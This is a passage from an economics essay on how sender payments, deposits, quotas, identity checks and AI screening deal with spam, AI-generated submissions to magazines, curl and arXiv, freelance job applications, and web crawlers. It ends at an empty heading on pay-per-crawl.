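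The most detailed reply was Debin Liu's *The Economics of Proof-of-Work* (2007), which proposed a hard puzzle for new senders and anyone caught sending spam, and an easy one for senders with a clean record. Liu cited the security company CipherTrust, which found that about 30 percent of email came from addresses it had never seen before and that more than 95 percent of this mail was malicious. On those figures, at most about 1.5 percent of all email came from honest new senders, the only people who would face the hard puzzle unfairly.

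Liu's scheme would probably have avoided the harm to honest senders, but the puzzle would add little, because a provider that can tell newcomers and spammers from everyone else can slow down or refuse their mail without it. Gmail now does this with its volume limits for new senders. John Levine reported on CircleID, an internet policy site, that Dwork herself had agreed that hijacked computers made proof of work unusable for email. Some website owners have since begun setting puzzles for crawlers.

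### Deposits that the recipient may keep

A puzzle wastes whatever it costs. On Laurie and Clayton's figures, six minutes of computing uses about a tenth of a cent's worth of electricity, and the recipient gets none of it. Loder and colleagues proposed the attention bond instead, a deposit that a stranger puts up with a message and that the recipient may keep. In an earlier version of the proposal, Loder, Van Alstyne and Wash (2004), in *An Economic Answer to Unsolicited Communication*, described how it would work:

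1. A stranger writes to Jones. Her server holds the message back and replies with the size of the bond she requires.
2. The stranger deposits the money with an escrow company, which keeps it for the time being.
3. The company tells Jones's server that it has the money, and the server delivers the message.
4. Jones reads the message and can claim the bond. If she does nothing, the company returns it to the stranger after a while.

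People whom Jones already knows are on a list that lets their mail through without a bond.

To compare bonds with other methods, Loder and colleagues describe each message with four numbers. The sender gains *s* if the recipient reads the message, and the recipient gains *r* from reading it. Sending costs the sender *c*ₛ, and reading costs the recipient *c*ᵣ. The sender knows *s* in advance, but the recipient learns *r* only by reading. A message does more good than harm overall if

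*s* + *r* > *c*ₛ + *c*ᵣ

Under open access, which is how email works without a filter, people send a message whenever *s* is more than *c*ₛ, regardless of its effect on the recipient.

Suppose sending an email costs 0.1 cents and reading one costs 4 cents, a little more than Rao and Reiley's 3.5. Jones receives an advertisement for pills, a stranger's note pointing out a mistake on her website, and a market researcher's survey. The values below are invented and in cents, and each pair gives the sender's gain followed by Jones's.

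| | Pill advertisement | Note about a mistake | Survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worth to the sender (*s*) | 1 | 3 | 200 |
| Worth to Jones (*r*) | 0 | 50 | 1 |
| Open access | 0.9 and −4 | 2.9 and 46 | 199.9 and −3 |
| Perfect filter | Blocked | 2.9 and 46 | Blocked |
| Tax of 4 cents | Not sent | Not sent | 195.9 and −3 |
| Bond of 10 cents | Not sent | 2.9 and 46 (bond returned) | 189.9 and 7 (bond kept) |

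The perfect filter costs nothing, makes no mistakes and removes exactly the messages that Jones would regret reading. It therefore blocks the survey, even though the survey is worth $2 to the researcher and would cost Jones only 3 cents. The tax stops the pill seller, but it also stops the helpful stranger, to whom the note is worth only 3 cents. The researcher easily pays the tax, so the survey still wastes Jones's time.

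With a bond, the pill seller expects to lose 10 cents on a message worth 1 cent and doesn't send it. The helpful stranger expects to get the money back and sends the message. The researcher sends the survey and loses the 10 cents but still has a large net gain, while Jones earns 7 cents. A bond can do better than even a perfect filter because it lets the sender compensate the reader, whereas a filter can only refuse a message.

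The rows add up to 245.8 cents for the bond, 196.9 for the tax (including the 4 cents the government collects), and 48.9 for the filter. Open access reaches 242.7, but only because the table contains a single pill advertisement. With 100 of them, open access would produce a net loss of 64 cents, and the other totals would stay the same.

In this example, the bond's advantage over the filter comes entirely from the survey. If most unwanted mail resembles Storm's, which earned its senders about 0.0004 cents a message, a bond would recover almost nothing. Loder and colleagues accept that a perfect filter does better in some cases, and that a bond can do harm where most mail from strangers is welcome.

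Recipients can also ask for too much. If the values of *s* and *r* are independent and spread evenly over a range, the bond that earns a recipient the most, assuming she keeps every one, is

½ × [(highest *s* − *c*ₛ) − (average *r* − *c*ᵣ)]

while the bond that is best for both sides together is *c*ᵣ minus the average *r*. If *s* goes up to 200 cents and the average message is worth nothing to Jones, she does best by charging $1.02, but 4 cents would be best overall. At her price, almost everyone with a message worth between 4 cents and $1.02 to them would give up on writing to her.

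The helpful stranger also has to trust Jones. Risking 10 cents to send a note worth 3 cents isn't sensible if the chance that she keeps the money is more than 29 percent. Loder and colleagues expected recipients to return many bonds, because returning one shows interest in hearing more and because strangers would avoid people known for keeping them. The escrow company also returns the money by default, so recipients don't have to do anything. Joseph and Thevaranjan (2008), in *Investigating pricing solutions to combat spam*, compared bonds with stamps in a separate model and found that bonds let more kinds of honest marketers take part and still produced less unwanted mail.

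Rao and Reiley raised the more practical objection that criminals could use hijacked accounts to collect bonds. A virus could make someone's computer write to accounts that a thief controls, and the thief would keep the victim's deposits. Even if the escrow company let each customer write to only ten strangers a day at 10 cents each, a botnet of a million computers could collect $1 million a day, compared with about $7,000 for Storm's pharmacy campaign. Loder and colleagues had warned in 2004 that viruses might secretly transfer money in this way. An escrow company could freeze suspicious accounts, as banks did with the pill sellers' accounts, but the pill sellers often found new banks.

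### Goodmail

The only large trial of paying to reach the inbox used a fee per message rather than puzzles or deposits. On 30 January 2006 AOL announced that it would use CertifiedEmail, a service from Goodmail Systems, and Yahoo planned to use it too. Senders would pay between a quarter of a cent and one cent per message, according to a *New York Times* report quoted in WisBlawg's *AOL & Yahoo to Charge for Bypassing Spam Filters* (2006). They also had to promise to write only to people who had agreed to receive their mail. In return, their messages would stay out of spam folders, with pictures and links intact, and they would receive reports on how many had arrived, according to the Associated Press' *Yahoo, AOL to charge some e-mail senders* (2006). Recipients paid nothing and saw a blue ribbon next to each certified message.

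Goodmail gave part of each fee to the mail provider. In *How Bad is Goodmail?* (2006), on his blog Internet and e-mail policy and practice, John Levine wrote that getting started cost about $10,000, partly because Goodmail's staff had to approve every "From:" line by hand. A penny a message was probably a hundred times what an ordinary newsletter cost to send, so Levine expected senders to use the service only for mail that absolutely had to arrive, such as bank statements. A bank that paid 50 cents each to mail a million statements could save $490,000 by sending them through Goodmail at a penny each.

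AOL and Yahoo had announced the service as a way to stop spam. Levine called this silly, because spammers would ignore the service and their mail would still arrive free of charge. Goodmail's certificate made wanted mail easier to recognize but did not make spam more expensive to send.

### The campaign against it

EFF called the service "pay to speak" and argued that it gave AOL a reason to make its free filters worse. A company that charges senders to skip its filter earns more when the filter blocks more of their mail. On 28 February a coalition of more than 50 groups launched a campaign at DearAOL.com. Its members included MoveOn, Gun Owners of America, the Humane Society and the founder of Craigslist, according to Free Press' *Diverse Coalition Teams Up to Fight AOL's 'Email Tax'* (2006). By May the campaign had 600 organizations and over 350,000 signatures, according to its letter to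 mail providers, published by MacTech (2006).

In April, AOL strengthened the campaigners' case when its servers began rejecting messages that mentioned DearAOL.com. The EFF reported that over 100 people who tried to email friends about the petition received permanent failure notices. AOL quickly fixed this after the publicity. EFF's *"Certified Mail" Allows Mass Mailers to Bypass Spam Filters* reported that when the service started, the first paid mailing campaigners noticed was an advertisement for the online shop Overstock, not a bank statement.

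The email industry was divided over the fee. *E-mail Executives Back AOL-Goodmail Deal* (Magill, 2006) quoted Dave Lewis of StrongMail, a mailing software company, who thought a fee would make marketers clean up their lists because cost was "an amazingly disciplining factor". Another executive, Al DiGuido, pointed out that AOL wasn't forcing anyone to pay. But the head of Return Path, a competing certification company, called the fee a "delivery tax" on senders who already behaved well.

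The fees might have been large enough to tempt AOL to let its filter block wanted mail. If each of AOL's roughly 22 million users had received one certified message a day at a quarter of a cent, the fees would have come to about 91 cents per user a year, shared with Goodmail. Even half of that is about four times the 11 cents per account that Yahoo spent on filtering. But Levine noted that one telephone call from a customer whose granddaughter's pictures had been blocked would wipe out the revenue from thousands of messages. *AOL, Yahoo Challenge Email Neutrality*, on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, likewise argued that users who missed wanted mail could switch to another provider. Both arguments depend on people noticing that mail is missing, and they often don't.

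The campaign did not stop Goodmail, but it helped preserve the free alternative. AOL backed away from an announced plan to phase out its enhanced whitelist, a free list of well-behaved senders, although Levine thought the press had misreported that plan. AOL and Yahoo later promised the EFF that they would keep admitting senders to their free lists based on mailing practices, not payment.

### Five years of few customers

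A year after the announcement, Seltzer (2007), in *Goodmail, One Year Later*, looked for signs of the service. Goodmail claimed just over 300 paying brands, but its list included only one bank. The American Red Cross, which both sides had used as an example, was still setting up its account. Seltzer's sister, a heavy AOL user, had never noticed a certified message. He found no sign of the damage the campaigners had predicted, and noticed that many of the signatures on their petition were names such as "buy vicodin online".

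More mail providers joined, including Comcast and Verizon, but senders saw little reason to pay. An industry blogger wrote in Spam Resource's *Mourning the Loss of DearAOL.com* that the vast majority of the mailing lists he knew of reached AOL without paying anyone.

Yahoo stopped giving priority to mail certified by Goodmail on 1 February 2010. Its staff said that the company wanted more control over incoming mail and did not want a contract obliging it to deliver messages. *Yahoo stops offering preferred delivery to Goodmail certified email* (2010), on the email delivery consultants' blog Word to the Wise, cites industry contacts who said that Yahoo had complained the previous summer about the quality of the mail Goodmail certified. Goodmail dropped some clients and stopped accepting new ones for a time, but apparently this was not enough. MediaPost's *Yahoo Ended Goodmail Systems Deal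 Early This Year* reports that a Yahoo manager later said the company could offer the same service itself.

Goodmail looked for a buyer, but the talks failed, according to Netimperative, a digital marketing news site. The company shut the service down on 8 February 2011.

### Why senders didn't pay

The strongest explanation for Goodmail's low uptake is that most honest senders already reached the inbox for free. Word to the Wise's *Goodmail shutting down* (2011) reports that Goodmail at one point gave its service away to customers of some email delivery companies, and the companies still struggled to get people to use it, so the fee was not the main obstacle. Setup may have been part of the trouble, since EmailKarma, another industry blog, considered it too complicated for many marketers. But a sender losing a lot of mail to spam filters would have put up with some inconvenience.

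Goodmail also had a financial incentive to be lenient, because senders paid it for each message. If it approved a bad sender, the mail providers' users received the unwanted mail. Email delivery services have a similar conflict of interest, but a mail provider can punish them by blocking their addresses. Yahoo had agreed by contract to deliver the mail Goodmail approved, so it could not block that mail without ending the contract.

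The lack of payment systems explains little about Goodmail, because a company that sends a million emails can pay an invoice. It matters much more for bonds, which would need millions of people to hold accounts and move a few cents at a time. Loder and colleagues wrote in 2004 that cheap ways to transfer such small sums were not yet widely available, and they worried that competing escrow companies would create incompatible systems.

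Bonds, compulsory postage and puzzles also work only if nearly everyone adopts them at about the same time. Suppose one sender in a hundred has an escrow account. A recipient who demands a bond from strangers would turn away 99 out of every 100 of them, including the honest ones, so she won't demand one, and senders then have no reason to open accounts. Voluntary schemes such as Goodmail's are easy to start, but spammers can decline to pay too, so the cost of spam stays the same. A compulsory scheme would raise that cost but is almost impossible to start. Filters and blocklists don't have this problem because one provider can install them alone and benefit immediately.

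People's dislike of paying to be heard also had an effect, though not a decisive one. Without the campaign, AOL might have closed its free list, which would have given senders a much better reason to buy certification. The protesters kept the free option, and most senders chose it. That suited nearly everyone except Goodmail and the senders whose mail was still blocked by mistake. Those senders had no cheap way to prove they were honest, as Fenollosa found with his own server.

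### Sender payment after ChatGPT

Language models have given the idea new supporters. In October 2023 the social network X began charging new users in New Zealand and the Philippines a dollar a year to post. Its owner, Elon Musk, wrote in April 2024 that a small fee for new accounts was the only way to curb bots, because AI could now easily pass the tests sites use to tell people from machines.

One company controls who posts on X, so it can impose a fee without waiting for anyone else to adopt it. Even a $1 fee adds a lot to spammers' costs if the platform bans them quickly. A spammer whose account posts 1,000 messages before a ban pays 0.1 cents per message, or $1,000 per million, compared with about $150 to write a million tailored messages with GPT-6 Luna. The fee doesn't stop spam from hijacked accounts, whose owners have already paid, and it may deter people who want to post only occasionally.

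Email postage would now stop some fraud that is harder to filter. Scammers who take $1,000 from each victim, and who triple Storm's success rate by tailoring their messages, earn about $242 per million emails. Goodmail's lowest price of $2,500 per million would make this unprofitable, unless they charged the postage to the owners of hijacked computers. It would not deter a fraudster who picks a few hundred finance departments and hopes to steal $100,000 from one of them.

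A charge of a quarter of a cent per email would also do little about generated text from people who write to one recipient at a time. A job seeker could send 500 generated applications for $1.25, a trivial sum next to a salary. A price that made applicants hesitate would have to be in dollars, and it would also keep out people who can't afford it, which is the usual complaint about magazine submission fees.

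## How editors, employers and software projects handle generated submissions

Editors, employers and the volunteers who maintain free software all ask strangers to write to them. Their inboxes are more like email than the web is, because senders decide what arrives and a person has to read each item to judge it. Until recently, the effort of writing a bug report or a short story limited the number of submissions. These inboxes are also harder to protect than email. A mail provider can distrust unknown senders because most of their email is unwanted, but a magazine looking for new writers wants to hear from people it doesn't know.

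### A magazine closes its inbox

In 2023 Clarkesworld, an American science fiction magazine, accepted submissions from anyone all year round and paid 12 cents a word, or $480 for a 4,000-word story. In a typical month it received about ten stories that it judged to be plagiarized, according to Black Gate's *Flood of AI-Written Fiction Shuts Down Clarkesworld Submissions*. In the first 20 days of February 2023 it banned more than 500 submitters, Newser reported. The magazine's editor wrote in *A Concerning Trend* (Clarke 2023) that 38 percent of that month's submissions had ended in bans. On 20 February he closed submissions after more than 50 generated stories arrived before noon.

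The stories were bad, and Clarke told Fortune (2023) that the people sending them had "absolutely no hope of selling to us." But generating and submitting them cost almost nothing. At today's prices GPT-6 Luna writes a 4,000-word story for 0.27 cents, so a sender breaks even if one story in 177,000 sells. Clarke also noticed that websites and channels promoting ways to "write for money" sent people to magazines that were always open to submissions and paid well. The promoters can earn money from their audience whether or not anyone sells a story.

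Neil Clarke, the editor of Clarkesworld, saw no good way to stop AI-generated submissions. In a post quoted in Axios' *Science fiction mag swamped by AI-penned stories* (2023), he wrote that detectors were unreliable and that charging people to submit would lose too many legitimate authors. He also warned that magazines might fall back on writers they already knew. Clarkesworld reopened to submissions in March 2023, still without a fee.

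A magazine can close to submissions for a few weeks because it receives more good stories than it can print. A software project that stopped accepting security reports would take a much bigger risk, since any report it ignored might describe a flaw that criminals could use.

### False bug reports, then true ones

Curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet, with many billions of installations. In April 2019 the project began paying people who reported security flaws. By September 2025 it was receiving three or four reports a week (Stenberg, 2025, *From suspicion to published curl CVE*). Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder, wrote that assessing a report usually occupied several of the security team's seven members for hours to days. Only a small fraction of the reports described real vulnerabilities.

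Many of the false reports came from chatbots. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, a set of slides from 2026, Stenberg examines a report about a function that didn't exist and a crash that never happened. LWN, a news site about free software, describes several remedies he tried. He asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, and three or four did before people stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open a new account the next day. Naming them in public helped a little.

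Curl stopped paying for bug reports on 31 January 2026, as *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) announced. In an explanation quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the project said that the money tempted people to invent flaws and that their reports overloaded the team. Curl couldn't raise the cost of a report in the break-even formula, so it cut the profit to zero.

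False reports to curl have practically disappeared since spring 2026, according to *ignore the slop* (Stenberg, 2026). Ending the bounty probably helped, but AI models also became much better at finding real flaws in those months, and curl's experience alone isn't enough to separate the two causes. It does show that the flood of reports didn't depend on the money. Stenberg's weekly report of 24 October 2026 describes a period of about ten new reports a day, roughly twenty times the rate of a year earlier. The hundreds of reports curl had received in recent months all involved AI and were typically accurate. If each report takes one person four hours, ten a day would occupy all seven members of the security team for nearly six hours a day.

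A spam filter wouldn't help here, because the reports are mostly true. Many describe combinations of settings that nobody would use, but curl can't just dismiss them. If it refuses to list a real flaw in the CVE program, the public catalogue of security flaws, someone can appeal and another body will list it. Stenberg (2026) therefore announced, in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, that from 26 October people should post reports of low or medium severity in public, where anyone can help assess them. Over 90 percent of recent reports fell below high severity. He conceded that each report would still take as much work and that attackers would get slightly more time to exploit the flaws. Curl also cut the number of code changes that a contributor may have waiting for review to two.

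On 5 November the curl project received a single automated email listing 45 claimed vulnerabilities, 44 of them of low severity. It came from a free scanning service run by Anthropic, which curl had signed up for (Stenberg, 2026, *curl on OSS-Scanner*). At four hours each, handling the reports would take one person more than a month of full-time work.

### Four new rules in a year

ArXiv is a website where scientists, mostly in physics, mathematics and computing, post papers before peer review. Volunteer moderators check each paper before it appears. ArXiv received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, which is arXiv's own announcement. The latter also produced almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators. ArXiv has responded with four rules:

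| Date | Rule |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | In computer science, review articles and position papers must pass peer review before arXiv will consider them |
| January 2026 | First-time submitters need an endorsement from an established arXiv author in their field |
| May 2026 | Authors who submit unchecked AI output face a one-year ban |
| October 2026 | Nobody may submit more than two papers a month or have more than three active at once |

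*Attention Authors* (2025) announced arXiv's rule on review articles. arXiv's reason, quoted by HKUST Library, was that language models had made papers without new results "fast and easy to write." Before the January rule, an email address at a reputable university was enough for an author to submit to arXiv (Library Learning Space, 2026).

ArXiv allows authors to use AI if they disclose it, so it needs proof of carelessness to ban them. CERN Courier (2026) gives as examples references to papers that don't exist and a leftover chatbot note telling the author to fill in the real numbers. An author who deletes the note and checks the references avoids the ban, even if the paper has little content. After a ban ends, the author's papers must be accepted at a peer-reviewed venue before arXiv will take them, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but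 unenforceable'*.

The monthly quota is meant for a different problem. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told 404 Media that a relatively small proportion of authors were sending many low-quality papers and delaying everyone else's by days or weeks (Gault, 2026). A quota suits that problem, although the astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get around it by having different co-authors submit.

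But the quota can't do much if ordinary authors caused most of the growth. If a typical researcher goes from submitting a paper every two months to submitting one a month, arXiv's volume doubles and nobody reaches the limit.

Avasthi (2026), a scientist who campaigns for open publishing, objects that the amount of science entering the record now depends on how many volunteers arXiv has. Rejected papers also count toward the quota, so one mistake can use up half of someone's monthly allowance. She is right about the volunteers, but papers were already waiting for their time before the quota, which mainly changes whose papers wait. ArXiv calls the quota a stopgap while it improves its tools for moderators.

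### What a cover letter used to tell an employer

Employers rarely need to read every application, but they have lost the information that a letter written for one particular job used to give them about its writer, even if they ignored every claim in it. Economists call this signalling, after work by Michael Spence in 1973. A signal is informative if people who have the quality it is meant to show can produce it more easily than people who don't.

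Suppose a freelance job would earn a worker $50, and a tailored application raises the chance of getting it by one percentage point, which is worth 50 cents. A programmer who understands the job needs two minutes to write one, which costs 33 cents at $10 an hour. Someone who barely understands it needs six minutes, which costs $1. Only the first will bother, so the employer can learn something from the tailoring. Once a language model can tailor the application for a fraction of a cent, both send one, and the employer can no longer tell them apart.

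In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) tested this on Freelancer.com, where workers bid for short jobs and attach a written proposal. They studied 61,000 coding jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, posted between January 2021 and July 2024, and the 2.7 million applications for them. They used the site's records to measure effort as the time between a worker opening a job's page and applying, which averaged about a minute and a half before ChatGPT.

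A language model scored each proposal from 0 to 18, using nine questions. Five were about tailoring, such as whether the worker had clearly read the job description, and counted double. The other four were about general qualities such as grammar. A proposal that was almost identical to another by the same worker got no points for tailoring.

Before ChatGPT, workers got higher scores for tailoring when they spent longer on a proposal, even among proposals by the same person. Workers who made more effort were also more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Each extra point for tailoring helped an applicant about as much as cutting their bid by $9.

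By 2024 a point on a proposal's score was worth only about $3. Among proposals written with the site's own AI tool, those that took the least time scored highest, and the scores no longer predicted who would do the job well. The average job drew 63 applications, up from 29. Employers seem to have considered about 17 of them, up from 12, so most of the additional applications went unread.

To estimate who gains and who loses, Galdin and Silbert built a model of the market from the data before ChatGPT and removed the written proposals from it. Employers in the model could judge workers only by price, reputation and other visible details. The results were:

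| | Change without written proposals |
|---|---|
| Hiring of the most able fifth of workers | −19% |
| Hiring of the least able fifth | +14% |
| Average wage | −5% |
| Workers' total gain from the market | −4% |
| Employers' total gain | Up by less than 1% |

Able workers lose because they tend to charge more, and without a letter they can do little to show that they are worth it. Reputation on the site is a poor substitute, since workers' visible characteristics explained only about 3 percent of the differences in ability. Employers end up with weaker workers but pay them less, so they are about as well off as before.

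The model probably overstates what has happened so far, because real employers still gave proposals about a third of the weight they once did. The economists also couldn't observe ability directly, so they inferred it from workers' bids and effort. The average winning bid fell by 4.6 percent after ChatGPT, close to the model's 5 percent, but more competition for each job could also have caused that.

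Most of the growth in applications came from more people applying. The number of workers in the sample rose 46 percent after ChatGPT's release, while applications per worker rose 23 percent and the number of jobs fell. A limit on each worker's applications would therefore have removed only part of the increase.

### What a $10 fee does

The magazine discussed earlier pays $480 for a story. A newcomer has written one story, and someone else has used GPT-6 Luna to generate 10,000 for a total of $27. The table compares what six remedies would cost each submitter.

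| Remedy | Newcomer with one story | Sender of 10,000 generated stories |
|---|---|---|
| Fee of $10 | $10 | $100,000 |
| Deposit of $10, returned for an honest attempt | $10 tied up until the editor replies | Up to $100,000 |
| Quota of two stories a month | Nothing | 417 years, or 417 accounts for a year |
| Endorsement by an established author | An email, if they know one | One willing endorser per account |
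| Proof of identity | A document and some privacy | Another person's identity after each ban |
| AI screening | A small risk of wrongful rejection | Little or nothing |

With the $10 fee, the mass sender has to sell 209 stories to break even, or one in every 48 submitted. Without it, one sale would cover the sender's costs many times over. For a newcomer, a single sale brings in 48 times the fee. A $10 fee would also be small for a job applicant compared with a salary.

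People rarely submit just once, though. A job seeker who applies for 100 jobs would owe $1,000, probably while they have no income. If the magazine buys one story in a hundred, the average submission earns $4.80, less than the fee. Clarke feared losing writers in the large part of the world where $10 is a day's pay or more, and writers who have no card that an American magazine can charge.

A much smaller fee would have most of the same effect. At $1, the mass sender pays $10,000 and has to sell one story in 480 to break even, while the average honest submission still earns $3.80 after the fee. The organizer can also charge only people who submit a lot. IJCAI, a large AI conference, set a fee of $100 per paper for 2026 but waived it for papers whose authors had submitted nothing else.

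Fees work badly when a flood of submissions comes from many people who send one or two each. Clarkesworld banned hundreds of separate accounts. If each belonged to a different person, a $10 fee would have cost each of them the same as an honest newcomer, and some would have thought it a reasonable price for a chance at $480.

A refundable deposit, like the attention bond for email, costs honest writers less than a non-refundable fee. If the deposit is $10 and the editor wrongly keeps one in 50, an honest submission costs 20 cents on average. But it still shuts out anyone who can't spare $10 or pay online, and the editor has to decide what counts as an honest attempt. A deposit wouldn't help curl today, because curl would have to return it on nearly every report.

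### Limiting and identifying people

A quota puts no burden on newcomers, and the right level depends on how fast an honest person can work. In 2023 Amazon limited self-publishing authors to three new books a day, which still allows 1,095 a year and can stop only the most extreme producers. ArXiv's limit allows 24 papers a year, few enough to affect some honest researchers.

Any quota fails if people can easily open more accounts, as curl's banned reporters did. ArXiv's endorsement rule makes new accounts harder to get. A doctoral student can simply email a supervisor for an endorsement, but an independent researcher may not know anyone to ask. In *Open Letter* (2026), one such researcher complains that arXiv refused to make an exception after the researcher disclosed a disability and asked for accommodation. A mass submitter needs to persuade only one careless endorser per account, since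 arXiv asks for an endorsement only the first time someone posts in a field. ArXiv could punish endorsers whose newcomers send junk, but endorsers would then have good reason to refuse everyone they don't know.

A newcomer who knows no one can still prove their identity, for example with a passport check. Proof of personhood reveals less, showing only that an account belongs to a real person who has no other account. World, a company co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, does this by scanning people's irises. Neither kind of proof shows who wrote a text, but both make bans and quotas harder to escape. If a mass sender can rent someone's identity for $20, and the editor bans the account after its monthly quota of two stories, each story costs the sender $10, as much as the fee would, while an honest newcomer pays nothing.

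Newcomers who must prove their identity give up some privacy, which matters to writers with good reason to use a pen name, and some people have no passport. Scientists lose less privacy because they already publish under their own names. A ban from arXiv therefore harms a researcher more than a ban from curl's reporting site harms someone with an invented username.

### Screening with AI

A language model can read submissions far more cheaply than an editor can. GPT-6.1 Sol reads 10,000 stories of 4,000 words each for $117, or about 1.2 cents a story. An editor who spent ten minutes on each story at $25 an hour would cost about $41,700.

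Clarke's complaint about detectors is less true now than it was in 2023, at least for stories written entirely by a person or entirely by a model. The magazine received as many as 12,000 submissions a year before the flood of generated stories, according to Gizmodo. If people wrote all 12,000, and the magazine rejected every story its detector flagged, a detector that wrongly flagged 2 percent would lead it to reject 240 stories a year. One that wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 would lead it to reject about one. An editor could reduce the harm further by reading flagged stories last instead of rejecting them.

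A magazine that refuses all generated fiction needs to know only whether a story was generated. ArXiv permits AI help, so its moderators have to judge whether a paper adds anything, which a detector can't measure. Curl's maintainers have to decide whether a real bug is also a security risk. Stenberg finds that AI models are still bad at this, so a model that sorted the reports would probably make many of the same mistakes as the models that wrote them.

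A sender with 10,000 generated stories can also run them all through the magazine's model for the same $117 and submit only the ones that pass.

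## Paying to read and charging crawlers

Editors and employers have to deal with whatever strangers send them, but people who read the web can pay a source they trust and ignore the rest. Many publishers hope that a flood of cheap text will lead more readers to pay.

If paid text is worth *w* to a reader and the best free text is worth *f*, a subscription at price *p* makes sense when

*p* < *w* − *f*

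Cheap text can raise or lower *f*. Suppose a home cook values a good recipe site at $6 a month and the free recipes online at $2, and would therefore pay up to $4 for the site. If junk fills the search results and halves the value of the free recipes, the cook would pay up to $5. If a free chatbot answers cooking questions and the cook values it at $5, the site can charge at most $1. People disagree about whether paid publishing will thrive or shrink because some are thinking of the junk and others of the chatbot.

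News should be safer than recipes, because no model can describe last night's council meeting until somebody has attended it, but facts spread quickly after publication. In *Paying for Information, Not for Clicks*, Mobius, Braghieri and colleagues (2026) studied AI answers to 1,974 searches about the war between the United States and Iran. On average, a news fact cited in those answers had appeared at 22.4 publishers. Fewer publishers would repeat the facts of a council meeting, but a reader who wants only the facts rarely needs the publisher that found them.

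### Few signs of new paying readers

The Reuters Institute at Oxford's annual survey of news readers found that 18 percent of people in 20 mostly wealthy countries had paid for online news in 2025, up from 17 percent two years earlier. Over roughly the same period, AI-generated text grew from a small share of new English articles to nearly half. If that growth made people in general more willing to pay, the figure should have risen by more than one percentage point.

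Some sellers did grow. The *New York Times* had more than 12 million subscribers by the end of 2025, and Substack, which hosts newsletters, went from 3 million paid subscriptions in February 2024 to 5 million in March 2025. Someone who pays for three newsletters counts three times in Substack's total, so its growth may come from people who already paid for text and now pay for more of it. Substack was also growing quickly before ChatGPT came out.

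Publishers still want to sell subscriptions. According to City and Regional Magazine Association's *Subscriptions Are Rising at Big News Publishers*, 76 percent of publishers in another Reuters Institute report named subscriptions and memberships as a revenue focus for 2026, compared with 68 percent for display advertising. They have a strong reason to prefer subscriptions, because advertising income depends on visits, and visits are falling.

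A 2025 Pew study, cited by Mobius and colleagues, found that people clicked on an ordinary result in 8 percent of Google searches that showed an AI summary above the results, compared with 15 percent of searches without one. They clicked on a link inside the summary in only 1 percent of the searches that had one. Google may show summaries mostly for simple questions, which would produce fewer clicks anyway. But a field study cited in The Next Web's *Cloudflare gives AI crawlers a September deadline* (2026) put the loss of clicks at about 40 percent, close to the 47 percent that Pew's figures imply.

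A page that loses 40 percent of its clicks has to appear in two thirds more searches to get the same number of views. This hurts careful writing far more than generated text, because an article by a paid writer needs thousands of times as many views to break even. A subscriber who pays $10 a month brings in the same revenue as 5,000 monthly views at $2 per thousand.

### Visitors that cost money

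A web server has to answer every request, whoever makes it. For decades site owners let search engines copy their pages because the search engines sent them visitors. AI companies' crawlers also copy pages, to train models or answer questions, but the people who ask often never visit the site. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from Cloudflare, a company that protects websites and speeds up their delivery. In mid-2025 Anthropic's crawler fetched 73,000 pages for every visitor Anthropic sent back. According to Ledger Insights, Cloudflare puts the range for AI crawlers at between a hundred and tens of thousands of pages per visitor.

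Read the Docs, which hosts manuals for free software, reported in 2024 that one crawler had downloaded 73 terabytes in a month and cost it more than $5,000, or about 7 cents per gigabyte. At that rate, sending 73,000 pages of 100 kilobytes each costs about 50 cents. The site earns 0.2 cents in advertising from the one visitor it gets in return, 1/250 of what it spent. Many small sites pay a flat fee for hosting, so they would notice nothing until the server slowed down. Sites that generate each page on request, such as those that show every past version of a program's code, can slow down after far fewer requests.

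In a March 2025 post titled "Please stop externalizing your costs directly into my face", Drew DeVault, who runs the code-hosting service SourceHut, complained that dealing with crawlers took 20 to 100 percent of his working time in any given week. Like the owner of an open relay, he was spending his own resources on someone else's traffic. Like a botnet, the crawlers he described used tens of thousands of home internet addresses and made only a request or so from each, which made blocklists nearly useless.

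Much of this traffic is of little use to the crawlers' owners. Conroy estimates in a Cloudflare blog post, *Making AI search smarter*, that more than half of the crawling by well-behaved bots fetches pages that haven't changed since the last visit. Crawling for training grew from 22 percent of crawler requests in spring 2025 to 52 percent in June 2026, according to InfoQ (2026).

### Puzzles for crawlers

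A site can list unwanted crawlers in a file called robots.txt, but crawlers can ignore it. Software developers who could neither persuade crawlers to stay away nor identify them returned to proof of work, which had failed against email spam. The best-known tool is Anubis, which the programmer Xe Iaso released in January 2025 after Amazon's crawler overloaded Iaso's own server. Before allowing access to a site, Anubis gives a puzzle to any visitor whose software identifies itself as "Mozilla", as nearly all browsers do and as crawlers posing as browsers must. Solving the puzzle takes about 65,000 tries on average, usually a second or so of computing, and gives the browser access for a week.

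The puzzle worked well at first. In March 2025 an administrator of GNOME, a free desktop system, reported that the project's code site had received 81,000 requests in two and a half hours, and that only 3 percent had passed. Some of the rest may have come from people who gave up or had turned off JavaScript, which browsers need to run the puzzle, but most probably came from crawlers.

Iaso argued that the extra work is negligible for one person but adds up for someone who copies pages in bulk. Tavis Ormandy, a security researcher at Google, calculated the cost to crawlers in August 2025. He counted 11,508 sites using Anubis, and a small rented computer could try about 2 million solutions a second. Since one solution opens a site for a week, a crawler could get passes for all of those sites in six minutes, for almost no money.

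Even a separate puzzle for every page would change little. Solving the puzzles for a billion pages would take about 65 trillion tries, which would keep the same small computer busy for a year and cost perhaps $100. Having the cheapest language model read those pages would cost over a thousand times as much. Laurie and Clayton's objection to email puzzles applies here too, because a puzzle hard enough to bother a large company would lock out anyone with an old phone.

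Anubis's own explanation calls the puzzle a placeholder until its developers find better ways to recognize automated browsers, and later versions added other checks. Much of its early success probably came from blocking the many crawlers that couldn't run JavaScript, which failed however easy the puzzle was, rather than from the computing it required. Their operators could fix this, and in August 2025 the code-hosting site Codeberg reported that crawlers had learned to solve the puzzles.

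### Pay per crawl, step by step

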